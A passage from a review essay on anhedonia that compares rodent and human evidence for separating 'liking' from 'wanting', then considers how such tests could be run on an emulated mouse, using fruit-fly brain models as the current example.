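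The evidence that stress reduces willingness to work is more consistent. In *Chronic non-discriminatory social defeat stress reduces effort-related motivated behaviors*, researchers exposed male and female mice to repeated defeat by aggressive mice. Both sexes did worse on a progressive-ratio schedule and shifted their choices in an effort-choice task. This stress had only a small effect on sucrose preference. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* reports that even one hour of restraint made rodents less likely to choose the reward that took more effort.

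Such effects may not last. In *Transient impact of chronic social stress on effort-based reward motivation*, mice with unlimited ordinary food worked less for tasty pellets immediately after ten days of social defeat, but the effect was gone a week later. The mice also poked their noses into the response holes less overall, so they may have been less active in general rather than less interested in the pellets specifically. *Social defeat-induced anhedonia* notes that sucrose drinking also tends to return to normal soon after the stress ends, and that stress can increase or decrease it depending on the procedure. Whether an animal appears anhedonic can therefore depend on the day it is tested.

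### What falls under chronic pain

In *Hedonic and motivational responses to food reward are unchanged in rats*, Okun, McKinzie and colleagues (2016) directly measured both liking and wanting in rats whose spinal nerves had been tied off to produce lasting pain. Three weeks later, the rats reacted to sucrose and quinine in their mouths as controls did. Their breakpoints for sucrose pellets were also normal for up to 120 days after the injury. In other rats, an injection that caused painful inflammation lowered breakpoints on the first two days, but they had returned to normal by the fourth.

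Cerqueira-Nunes, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) report in one passage of *Dysregulation of Hedonic Processing in Chronic Pain* that the nerve-injured rats press less for sucrose, and in another that they press normally. Okun and colleagues' own summary of the experiment supports the second account.

Other studies did find reduced motivation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Processing under Chronic Pain from the Perspective of "Liking" and "Wanting"*, describe experiments by Schwartz and colleagues in which mice with nerve injury or inflammation worked less for food on a progressive-ratio schedule, where each reward requires more responses than the last. The mice worked normally when the number of responses was fixed, and their sucrose preference and daily food intake did not change. Rats with inflammation, tested by Hipólito and colleagues, also worked less for sucrose only when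 the required number of responses kept rising. Since these animals worked normally when the requirement was fixed, they were probably not in too much pain to respond.

Results on sucrose preference are much less consistent. In *Persistent pain alters AMPA receptor subunit levels in the nucleus accumbens*, nerve injury lowered rats' preference for sucrose after one and two weeks but didn't change how much they drank in total. In *µ-Opioid and Dopamine-D2 Receptor Expression in the Nucleus Accumbens* (2020), injured rats drank less sucrose but still preferred it to water. In *Persistent neuropathic pain selectively impairs hedonic and motivational aspects of eating* (2026), injured mice of both sexes worked less for chocolate pellets, and males also had a lower sucrose preference. All the mice ate normal amounts of ordinary food.

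Liu and colleagues conclude that chronic pain reduces 'wanting' and that its effect on 'liking' is uncertain. This is reasonable, but much of the uncertainty comes from treating sucrose preference as a test of 'liking'. Taste reactions are better evidence, and they were normal in Okun and colleagues' rats. The behavior of mice with spinal cord injuries in *Transient Reflexive Pain Responses and Chronic Affective Nonreflexive Pain Responses* is also consistent with a loss of motivation. After 12 weeks, the mice took longer than controls to start eating a piece of chocolate and approached it less often, but they ate just as much.

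The length of the test may explain some of the null results. *Spared nerve injury decreases motivation in long access homecage* found no significant effect of nerve injury in mice on several short tests, including tests of hedonic choice. The researchers suspected that the tests were too brief, and the injured mice did show lower motivation when they could work for food in their home cages over a long period. Okun and colleagues' normal breakpoints therefore do not rule out a loss of motivation that appears only over longer periods.

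### The tests compared

The tests differ mainly in how much the animal has to do to get the reward, and this largely determines which loss, of liking or of wanting, each test can detect. Learning can affect all of them, except the taste reactivity test when it uses a familiar kind of taste.

| Test | What the animal must do | Component that dominates | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste reactivity | React to a solution that an experimenter infuses into its mouth | 'Liking' | Difficulty moving the mouth or paws |
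| Lick cluster size | Go to a spout and keep licking | 'Liking', with some 'wanting' | Weak 'wanting' can also shorten clusters |
| Anticipatory contrast | Drink a weak solution while expecting a better one | Learned expectation of reward | Low scores that have little room to fall |
| Sucrose preference | Find the sweet bottle, choose it and keep drinking | None; it mixes 'liking', 'wanting' and learning | Not knowing which bottle is sweet |
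| Runway | Run to a reward | 'Wanting' | Faster learning or general restlessness |
| Progressive-ratio schedule | Keep responding as each reward costs more | Readiness to work | A less pleasant reward also lowers the breakpoint |
| Lever or free chow | Press for a better food or eat a poorer one without pressing | Readiness to work | The foods differ in more than effort |
| Maze with a barrier | Climb for a larger reward or walk to a smaller one | Readiness to work | Weaker interest in the size of the reward |

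## Liking and effort in people

Unlike rats, people can say whether they enjoy sugar, so researchers can compare what people say they feel with how they behave in effort and taste tests. On average, depressed people are a little less willing to work for rewards, but they seem to find sweet tastes about as pleasant as other people do. This looks like motivational anhedonia without consummatory anhedonia, although the human evidence for the split is weaker than the rodent evidence and some drug experiments contradict it.

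### The Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task

Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009), in *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, adapted Salamone's lever-or-chow task for people. Participants repeatedly choose between an easy option and a hard one. The easy option is to press a button 30 times in 7 seconds with the dominant index finger, for $1. The hard option is to press it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand, for an amount that varies from $1.24 to $4.30. Finishing the presses does not guarantee the money. Before each choice, the screen shows the chance of winning, which is 12%, 50% or 88% and is the same for both options. If the chance is 50% and the hard option offers $4, the hard option is worth $2 on average and the easy one 50 cents.

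Participants played for 20 minutes. A hard trial took about 30 seconds and an easy one about 15, so people who often chose the hard option had time for fewer trials. Treadway and colleagues wanted this trade-off so that nobody could do best by always choosing the same option. It may have been weaker than they intended, because they paid each person for only two wins, picked at random. Someone who understood this rule would gain little from winning more often and should have tried to make each win as large as possible.

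The 61 students also filled in questionnaires. Those with higher scores on the Chapman anhedonia scales chose the hard option less often (p = 0.004), but the effect was small. The researchers' statistical model implies that an anhedonia score one standard deviation higher would lower a student's rate of choosing the hard option from 50% to about 46%. The effect was larger when the hard option paid more than $3.50 and the chance of winning was 50%. On those trials, the same difference in anhedonia would lower the rate from 50% to about 35%. Every student completed at least 96% of the trials, so the hard option was not too difficult for them.

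These participants were students, not patients. *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* (Slaney, Perkins and colleagues, 2023) cites a later study by Treadway and others in which people with major depression chose the hard option less often than healthy people. It also cites studies in which depressed people gave up earlier on a progressive-ratio task and squeezed a handgrip with less force for money.

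### How large the effort deficit is

Pillny, Renz and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Decision Making in Psychopathology*, combined 68 studies of effort tasks. The studies compared about 4,100 healthy people with about 3,700 people who had, or were at risk of, schizophrenia, depression or bipolar disorder. The table gives each difference as *g*, roughly the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative *g* means that the group with or at risk of a disorder was less willing to work.

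| Group | Number of effect sizes | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 51 | −0.40 | −0.49 to −0.30 |
| Bipolar disorder | 12 | −0.39 | −0.62 to −0.16 |
| Major depression | 27 | −0.28 | −0.45 to −0.12 |
| No diagnosis, but high anhedonia or low motivation | 15 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 |

Depressed people are less willing to work on average, but the difference is small. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen depressed person would be less willing to work than a randomly chosen healthy person about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The groups overlap too much for an effort score to be a sound basis for diagnosing anyone.

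The bottom row is more surprising, because these people mostly resemble Treadway and colleagues' more anhedonic students, yet on average they worked as hard as anyone else. The confidence interval is compatible with a small deficit but not a moderate one. Either anhedonia has to be severe before it affects effort on these tasks, or the early result in students was partly due to chance.

The depression studies also disagree with one another more than chance would explain. In *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort*, 52 people with major depression did not differ from 27 others on any measure of decision-making, although those with more anhedonia were more deterred by physical effort. *Using the grip strength effort task to measure reward processing dysfunction* reports less willingness to exert effort in 40 depressed people than in 59 healthy ones,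 but only after the researchers excluded participants who chose the hard option every time, whatever the reward. More than a quarter of the depressed participants did this, compared with 8.5% of the healthy ones. They also had more severe depressive symptoms than the other participants. Perhaps they wanted to please the experimenter or did not weigh the options, but whatever the reason, a deficit that appears only when more than a quarter of the patients are excluded is not very convincing.

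Low willingness can also have several causes. Pillny and colleagues reviewed nine studies that fitted mathematical models to people's choices, and concluded that depressed people are more sensitive to effort, which corresponds to a higher *k* in the value model of effort choice. However, one of the nine, *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, found normal sensitivity to effort. Its depressed participants were more inclined to reject offers in general, which the researchers acknowledge might not be specific to effort. Fatigue is another possible cause, and a tired person may want a reward as much as ever. In *Examining effects of effort and reward magnitude on effort-cost decision-making* (2026), which included 32 people with current or past depression, those with more fatigue were less willing to accept offers with small rewards or high effort.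 *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* (Steward, Culbreth and colleagues, 2026) links fatigue to depressed people's choices about mental effort.

People with schizophrenia often have trouble with the thinking that effort tasks require. Two of the modelling studies found that around 70% of patients made choices that did not systematically reflect the rewards and odds on offer, and this pattern was associated with poorer cognitive function. These patients could score low without any loss of 'wanting'. Medication may also affect scores. None of the 68 studies excluded people taking psychiatric drugs, and many antipsychotics block dopamine receptors, which makes rats choose the easier option.

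### Sweet tastes in depression

The closest human equivalent of the taste reactivity test is to give people sugar solutions of different strengths and ask how pleasant each one is. In three such studies cited by Slaney and colleagues (Amsterdam et al., 1987; Berlin et al., 1998; Dichter et al., 2010), depressed people found the solutions about as pleasant as healthy people did. The introduction to an earlier version of *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* claims more broadly that depressed people's enjoyment of pleasant experiences in the moment is relatively well preserved.

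These studies are evidence against a large loss of pleasure in sweetness, but they could have missed a small one. A study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the effort deficit in depression. There seems to be no meta-analysis of taste ratings to compare with Pillny and colleagues' results for effort. A statistically significant difference in effort and a non-significant difference in taste therefore do not show that depression reduces effort more than it reduces pleasure.

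Rating scales can also miss real changes. Slaney and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which people with past depression, or adolescents with depressive symptoms, rated chocolate about the same as healthy people did but had different brain responses to it. The different responses don't prove that they enjoyed the chocolate less. But someone who has enjoyed little for months might call sugar "quite pleasant" compared with everything else, and so give it the same rating as a healthy person who enjoys it much more.

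The rewards differ too. In Pillny and colleagues' meta-analysis, 100 of the 115 effect sizes came from tasks that paid money, while the taste studies used sugar. A depressed person might care less about a few dollars but still enjoy sugar and be willing to work for it. Salamone and colleagues avoided this problem in rats by using sucrose to test both effort and taste reactions.

### A battery of tests borrowed from rodents

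Slaney and colleagues gave the same people tests of motivation and of sensitivity to sugar. They screened 380 volunteers online with the Snaith–Hamilton Pleasure Scale (SHAPS), a questionnaire that measures people's ability to enjoy things over the last few days, and invited those with high or low anhedonia scores to the laboratory. Of the 57 people with high anhedonia who came, only 32 still met the criterion when they filled in the questionnaire again. In the low group, 34 of 44 still met theirs. Some change is normal when researchers select people for extreme scores, but the high group was clearly unstable. A study that relied on the first questionnaire alone would have counted 25 people as anhedonic who no longer met the criterion.

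The main analysis compared the 32 with the 34. In one test, participants pushed a joystick to chase a dot along an on-screen runway for 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. Both groups pushed harder when more points were at stake, and the anhedonic group pushed as hard as the other (p = 0.95). In a British version of the Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task, with prizes of up to £2, the anhedonic group chose the hard option 29% of the time, compared with 36% for the other group (p = 0.039). This difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed one outlier (p = 0.109).

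In the third test, participants sipped weak sugar solutions, spat them out and said whether they could detect any sugar. The anhedonic group needed a stronger solution to detect it (p = 0.037). Participants did not rate how pleasant the solutions were, so the test did not measure liking. As in the sucrose preference test, a dulled sense of taste could be mistaken for a loss of pleasure. Two of the studies of depressed patients also found that patients were worse at detecting sucrose, but the third did not.

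Scores for detecting sugar had almost no correlation with choices of the hard option (*r* = −0.02). Slaney and colleagues suggest that anhedonia may include subgroups, with some people less sensitive to reward and others less willing to work for it. The result is consistent with this, but also with detecting sugar having little to do with reward. The battery included no learning task, so it could not show whether some participants had trouble learning what brings a reward. Researchers would need to measure effort, pleasure and learning in many patients to test for subgroups.

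### Blocking dopamine or opioids

*Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues, 2020) came closer to repeating the rodent drug experiments in people. The researchers gave each of 131 healthy volunteers amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors; naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors; or a placebo. On each trial, a screen showed which reward was on offer, either chocolate-flavoured milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm. The volunteers rated how much they wanted it and then squeezed a handgrip. A harder squeeze gave them a better chance of getting that reward instead of the milk or stroke they liked least. Afterwards they rated how much they liked what they received.

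Electrodes recorded activity in the corrugator muscle, which people use to frown, and the zygomaticus, which they use to smile. If people respond as rats do, both drugs should reduce effort, but only naltrexone should weaken the facial reaction to a reward as the person receives it.

| Measure | Placebo | Amisulpride | Naltrexone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force for milk (% of maximum) | 80 | 75 | 74 |
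| Force for touch (% of maximum) | 76 | 78 | 74 |
| Slope of smiling against liking | 5.7 | 0.6 | −7.9 |

Both drugs slightly reduced the force people used to get milk, and their effects differed significantly between milk and touch (p = 0.01). People on either drug also frowned more than those on the placebo while waiting to work for milk. Yet neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. Lower effort without a change in reported desire would be expected if the drugs weakened 'wanting' but not considered desire. The drugs might also have made squeezing feel more tiring, although maximum grip was similar in all three groups.

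The smiling result is less certain. People in the placebo group smiled more at rewards they liked more, which gives the positive slope in the table. People given naltrexone smiled less at the rewards they rated highest, giving a negative slope. This fits the idea that opioids drive the hedonic reaction, but the overall effect of the drugs on the slope was not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.09), though a further analysis supported a difference between naltrexone and placebo.

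Korb and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that only the opioid blocker affected facial reactions while people consumed the rewards. The amisulpride group's slope was between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Showing that opioids matter more than dopamine for the reaction would require a clear difference between the two drug groups. The dose of amisulpride was also at the low end of the range that blocks dopamine signalling (smaller doses can increase it), so a stronger block might have had a larger effect on smiling.

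The unchanged liking ratings are also puzzling, since other researchers have found that opioid blockers make food less pleasant. Korb and colleagues point out that their milk drinks differed in chocolate flavour but not in sugar, fat or calories, and opioids may matter more when one food is richer than another. For touch, *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood* reports that morphine changed neither the force people used to be stroked nor their facial muscle activity.

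### Pleasure from music

The clearest evidence that dopamine affects felt pleasure comes from music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), 27 healthy people listened to songs three times: once after taking levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, once after the dopamine blocker risperidone and once after a placebo. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased their pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear more of it, while risperidone reduced both. According to the UB Institute of Neuroscience's *Dopamine modulates reward experiences elicited by music*, risperidone also made it harder for them to experience chills, the shivers some people feel at an especially moving passage. They would also pay more of their own money for songs after levodopa than after risperidone.

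Sedation might explain the effect of risperidone, but it cannot explain why people reported more pleasure on levodopa, which raises dopamine. Anyone who defends a clean split between 'wanting' and 'liking' has to account for the levodopa result.

Opioid drugs had nearly the opposite pattern of effects. In *The role of opioid transmission in music-induced pleasure*, Mas-Herrero, Ferreri and colleagues used a similar procedure and gave 21 people the opioid oxycodone, naltrexone and a placebo on different days. While each song played, participants pressed one of four buttons to report no pleasure, low pleasure, high pleasure or chills. The drugs changed neither the pleasure they reported nor how often they had chills. But during the most pleasurable moments, skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotional arousal, increased more after oxycodone than after naltrexone (p = 0.03).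 The same happened when participants won larger sums of money in another task, but not when they lost money.

The drugs also had no significant effect on how much people would pay for a song. The statistical evidence strongly favoured no effect on pleasure but was inconclusive about payment. Earlier experiments with naltrexone had given mixed results. The drug reduced musical pleasure in one by Mallik and others. In a larger one by Laeng and others, it left reported pleasure unchanged but made people's pupils dilate less during chills.

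One possible explanation is that opioids produce a bodily hedonic reaction that people may not notice. This would fit Berridge's idea of unfelt 'liking', which the hidden-face experiments also tried to show. But sweating and pupil size are signs of arousal, which unpleasant things can also cause, so they are weaker evidence of 'liking' than a rat's tongue protrusions, which differ between sweet and bitter tastes.

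Mas-Herrero and colleagues suggest that dopamine acts as a gateway to musical pleasure. Much of the enjoyment of a song depends on remembering it, paying attention and anticipating what comes next, and dopamine contributes to all of these. Enjoying the taste of sugar depends on them much less. Dopamine could therefore be unnecessary for a rat's reaction to sucrose and still affect how much a person enjoys a song. Another possibility is that people report a strong urge to keep listening as pleasure.

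The rodent results show that one kind of hedonic reaction, to tastes, can survive without dopamine. They do not justify saying that dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure in people. Mas-Herrero and colleagues recommend adding taste tests to music experiments. If levodopa increased people's enjoyment of songs but not their reactions to sugar, this would support the view that dopamine affects musical pleasure through anticipation or attention.

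### What questionnaires measure

Questionnaires separate the two forms of anhedonia only partly. Slaney and colleagues point out that the SHAPS asks mainly about enjoying rewards, with items such as "I would be able to enjoy my favourite meal". The Chapman scales also ask about interest and desire, such as whether a person has had little desire to try new kinds of food. This may explain why both they and Treadway and colleagues found that choices of the hard option were related to Chapman scores but not reliably to SHAPS scores. The two questionnaires still share about 30% of their variation, based on a correlation of 0.55 in Treadway and colleagues' students (ignoring the sign, because high SHAPS scores meant more pleasure).

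Some questionnaires have separate scales for anticipatory and consummatory pleasure. *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* reports that young people with more consummatory anhedonia liked the rewards less but did not want them significantly less. Those with more anticipatory anhedonia wanted and liked the rewards less, and were also less willing to work for them. The consummatory scale therefore seems fairly specific to liking, while the anticipatory scale reflects reductions in both wanting and liking. However, the wanting, liking and willingness measures were also self-reports, and a gloomy person may give low answers to all such questions.

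*Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia* reports that people with anhedonia performed about as well as others on an effort task but rated their own performance as worse. Their liking for the work also fell more steeply as it became harder, although they found it no more effortful than others did. Their performance alone would not have shown this difference.

### Why tasks and self-reports agree weakly

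The clearest correlations between Chapman scores and hard choices were just under 0.3 in the studies by Treadway and colleagues and by Slaney and colleagues. Pillny and colleagues note that effort tasks often correlate weakly or non-significantly with motivation questionnaires, though they agree better with clinical interviews and with people's reports during daily life.

Random error in the tasks is probably not the main reason. When researchers split a session of the Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task in half, the two halves correlated at 0.87 to 0.96. In the grip-strength study, people made fairly similar choices when they repeated the task three to five weeks later. But different effort tasks correlate only weakly to moderately with each other. Someone who will press a button for money may not be equally willing to do mental arithmetic for it, so there may be no single "willingness to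 work" for a questionnaire to match.

Combining two kinds of loss in one score also weakens the correlation. Suppose a questionnaire adds up lost pleasure and lost motivation, and that the two are unrelated and vary equally. If an effort task correlates at 0.4 with lost motivation and not at all with lost pleasure, its correlation with the total score will be

0.4/√2 = 0.28

These numbers are invented, but they show that a correlation as weak as those in the two studies could arise even if the task is a good measure of motivation, because the questionnaire may also measure something else.

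Questionnaires and tasks also cover different situations. A questionnaire may ask about the past few days or about life in general, while a task measures choices in a laboratory over perhaps 20 minutes, after an experimenter has arranged the appointment, explained the options and started the game. A depressed person at home has to think of something to do, expect it to be worthwhile and begin without a prompt. Someone who finds this very hard could still press a button 100 times for $4.

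Korb and colleagues' procedure avoids some of these problems because it measures effort, reported pleasure and facial reactions for the same reward in a single trial. They used it with healthy volunteers, but it could also show whether depressed patients who squeeze less hard for chocolate milk enjoy it less when they get it.

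## Testing an emulated animal that seeks less reward

An emulated mouse could not say what it enjoys, so researchers would have to test it much as they test living rodents. Nobody has emulated a mouse yet, and the closest thing to a complete emulated animal, a fruit fly, lacks most of what the tests for anhedonia require.

### The state of brain emulation

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to groom dust off itself, walks on and starts to eat. According to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the program joins a model of the fly's brain to an 87-joint model of its body. The two models exchange sensory signals and movement commands every 15 milliseconds of simulated time.

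The brain model comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They took the wiring from an electron-microscope map of a real fly's brain, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million connections. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire:

*T* d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *V*₀)

*τ* d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

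Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input still acting on it. *T* (20 milliseconds) sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest, and *τ* (5 milliseconds) sets how fast the input fades. When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises *g* in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse; an inhibitory neuron lowers it by the same amount. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. Solving the equations shows that about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire, and that the effect of activating them once has almost disappeared after a tenth of a second.

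Nothing in these equations changes the strength of a synapse. In Eon Systems' announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) acknowledges that the fly cannot form long-term memories. The company adds that hunger, hormones and other internal states are largely missing.

The fly's realistic gait is also not evidence that the brain model is right, because the model supplies only a few signals for steering and speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. *The digital sphinx* demonstrates the problem by training a model of a worm's brain to drive a fly's body. A reviewer of that paper found the result a satisfying imitation of fly behaviour and said the main aim was to dispel Eon's claims. Andregg calls the virtual fly "a real uploaded animal", but Mineault (2026) says in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly.

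Better maps should reduce the guesswork. Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) announced a complete wiring map of a male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Unlike the map behind Eon's fly, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. The Champalimaud Foundation (2026) reports that researchers have used the new map to identify every taste receptor neuron on the fly's body and trace its signals to circuits for feeding, walking, hormone release and courtship. However, Januszewski and Jain call a wiring map "a static resource", which researchers have to combine with other information to study learning.

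Emulations of mammals are much further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. In November 2025, the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* described a simulation of a whole mouse cortex at rest, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its neurons have branches and are far more detailed than those of the fly model. But a cortex alone has no accumbens, ventral pallidum, midbrain dopamine neurons or brainstem, so none of the tests could be run on it.

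In *CerebroSim* (September 2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. They derived the model from magnetic resonance scans, which can show bundles of fibres but not individual synapses, and the computer regenerates synapses by a rule instead of storing them all. The simulation is a major achievement in computing, but it doesn't copy anyone's wiring. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. That would take a map about 500 times the size of the existing one, which covers a cubic millimetre.

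### Sugar and the fly's feeding neurons

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a jointed feeding tube. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head, and MN9 fired faster as the sugar signal grew stronger. Activating bitter-sensing neurons as well reduced MN9's firing, much as bitterness discourages a real fly from extending its proboscis.

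They had partly tuned the model to do this. Its one free parameter is the effect of a single synapse, and they set it so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum. But the tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because the same sugar signal activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths and in only one of 100 when they shuffled those strengths at random.

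Shiu and colleagues also switched on 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region, one type at a time, both in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and ten of them made the flies lift that segment. Four of the 95 types that the model had ruled out also made the flies lift it. Of all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were correct.

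Andregg presents this figure as "91% behavior accuracy", which is misleading because the predictions were about which neurons respond to a signal and whether a fly extends its proboscis, not how a freely moving fly behaves. The experiment on 106 types also inflates the figure, because predicting no response every time would have been correct for 92 of them. Without that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one tuned number.

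None of this is evidence of 'liking'. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* reports that a signal in a living fly crosses only three or four synapses from the taste neurons to the motor neurons. The model passes activity along this short path and MN9 fires, as in a reflex. It responds to sugar in the same way whether the fly is supposed to be starving or full, whereas even decerebrate rats, which rely on the brainstem, accept a taste more readily when they are hungry. The model also cannot learn to reject a sweet taste that was followed by illness.

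Living flies may do more than this. Hunger changes how they respond to sugar, mainly by acting on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons they connect to. Programmers could add this effect to the model, but that would only match what a decerebrate rat can do. Extending the proboscis is also the first step in eating, so it is closer to accepting food than to licking the lips after tasting it. Ibrahim Tastekin, who worked on the taste map of the male fly, told the Champalimaud Foundation that the link between stimulus and behaviour is "more hard-wired" for taste than for other senses. Taste is therefore a sensible place to start an emulation, but a response that depends so directly on the wiring provides little evidence about pleasure.

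### What each test would need

Nobody has run a taste reactivity test or a progressive-ratio schedule on an emulated rodent, so we have to infer the requirements from how the tests work in living rodents.

For taste reactivity, the emulation would need simulated taste receptors that send the brain realistic signals for sucrose and quinine, brainstem circuits that turn those signals into tongue protrusions and gapes, and a mouth, tongue and forepaws to carry out the movements. It would also need the accumbens, the ventral pallidum and other forebrain structures, with working connections to the brainstem, or the test would detect only reflexes. Researchers wouldn't need the cannula or the camera, because the program could deliver the taste directly and log every movement. A mouse's lick takes about a tenth of a second, so a body that updated every 15 milliseconds, like Eon's fly, would have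 about seven updates per lick. This is probably enough to count licks but may be too coarse to tell a small tongue protrusion from a mouth movement.

The movements would have to come from the modelled neurons. If engineers trained a controller to imitate a mouse's face, as they did for the fly's legs, a signal meaning "sugar" could trigger normal lip-licking even if the modelled forebrain was working badly. Shuffling the connection strengths, as Shiu and colleagues did, would help to detect this. If the mouse still licked its lips at sugar after the shuffle, the controller would be producing the reaction.

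A progressive-ratio schedule requires more of the animal. The mouse has to know what the lever does, so its synapses must either be able to change or have kept the strengths they had before the scan. It has to get hungry, which requires a simulated body that uses energy and sends the brain the right hormonal and neural signals. Its dopamine has to respond to cues, actions and rewards at the right moments.

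Pressing the lever must also take effort. A simulated leg may not tire or burn energy, and a mouse that never tired and had nothing else to do might press until the session ended, which would hide a real loss of 'wanting'. But if its muscles were too weak or the lever too stiff, it might stop early even though it 'wanted' food as much as ever.

### Omissions that look like anhedonia

The most likely omission from the emulation is working dopamine signalling. A wiring map can show where dopamine neurons send their fibres, but not how much dopamine they release, how quickly the dopamine transporter clears it, or how the receiving neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy captures very little molecular information, including which receptors a synapse has. They also say that models still largely omit neuromodulation, in which dopamine and similar messengers adjust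 how neurons respond to their other inputs.

Shiu and colleagues treated dopamine neurons as ordinary excitatory neurons. In their model, a dopamine neuron briefly excites its targets but never changes how they respond to other inputs. They warn that the model will represent these neurons less well than others and do badly on circuits with a lot of neuromodulation.

A mouse built in the same way would have every dopamine neuron and every connection, but it might behave like a rat with a 6-OHDA lesion, ignoring sugar across the cage but licking its lips when sugar reached its mouth. This is a guess. If the false excitation were strong, the mouse might instead become restless and press the lever too much. Even a realistic dopamine system could be set at the wrong level. The mice with 10% of the normal amount of dopamine transporter sought sweets more keenly than other mice, although only that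 one protein had changed.

Other omissions could also look like a loss of 'liking'. The fly model leaves out neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers that include the brain's own opioids and orexin. Drugs that mimic these two messengers increase hedonic reactions when they act at the hotspots, so a mouse emulated without them might react only weakly to sugar.

The fly model also assumes that every neuron is silent until something excites it. An inhibitory neuron reduces the firing of its targets, so it has no effect on a target that is already silent. Shiu and colleagues suggest that this is why their model wrongly predicted that a type of neuron called Phantom would not activate MN9. In a living fly, Phantom may trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron.

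The same assumption could cause serious errors in an emulated mouse, because many neurons in the accumbens and olfactory tubercle act on the ventral pallidum by inhibiting it. If the modelled pallidum had no activity of its own, most of those signals would be lost. It might even be as quiet as a living rat's pallidum after researchers inactivate it with a drug, which makes the rat react to sugar with disgust. An emulated mouse that gaped at sugar might therefore have an accurate wiring map but the wrong baseline activity.

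Mistakes about which neurons excite and which inhibit could also change the reaction to a taste. Shiu and colleagues assumed that glutamate, a common transmitter, is inhibitory in flies. When they made it excitatory instead, the bitter signal no longer suppressed MN9, even though the wiring was the same.

Missing hunger signals or a lack of plasticity could lower a breakpoint without affecting 'liking' or the capacity for 'wanting'. The model may also have no fault. If the original mouse had motivational anhedonia when researchers scanned it, an accurate emulation should have it too.

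### A hypothetical mouse

Suppose a mouse reached a breakpoint of 118 before researchers scanned its brain, but its emulation reaches only 32 on the same schedule. This case and its numbers are invented.

The researchers would first have to make sure that the difference is real. If the living mouse's breakpoint varied between 95 and 145 over ten sessions, and the emulation's between 25 and 40 over ten runs with different random noise, chance would be an unlikely explanation. They would also need the living mouse's results on every other test, collected in advance because mapping a brain synapse by synapse destroys it. The team that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex similarly recorded 76,000 cells while the mouse watched video clips, then removed the tissue, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*.

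The tests could go in this order:

| Step | Measure | Living mouse | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Movement | Presses per second when few are needed | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1. Learning | Sessions needed to switch to a new lever | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Reward at one press | Pellets taken in half an hour | 40 | 38 |
| 3. Effort choice | Share of food earned by pressing, with free chow available | 75% | 30% |
| 3. Effort choice | Total food eaten | 0.8 g | 0.8 g |
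| 4. Taste reactions | Hedonic reactions to sucrose | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 4. Taste reactions | Aversive reactions to quinine | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| 5. Learned aversion | Hedonic reactions to a new sweet taste, before and after pairing with nausea | 5.5, then 0.8 | 5.3, then 1.0 |
| 6. Restored dopamine signalling | Breakpoint | Not applicable | 95 |

Each test can start from the same saved copy of the mouse, so earlier tests need not leave it tired, full or better trained. The order of the tests still matters, because some results are hard to interpret until researchers have ruled out simpler problems.

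Movement and learning come first because they are the easiest to check. If the emulation pressed the lever at half the normal speed, the researchers would check the simulated body for faults before checking the brain. The learning check uses a new lever because an emulation that can't learn might still remember the old one from before the scan.

In the second step, the emulation has to press the lever once for each pellet. It takes almost as many pellets as the living mouse did, so it must know what the lever does and be hungry enough to eat. If it took hardly any, it might lack hunger, or it might have lost nearly all its 'wanting', like the mice that cannot make dopamine. In that case, the researchers could skip the effort choice and test taste reactions next.

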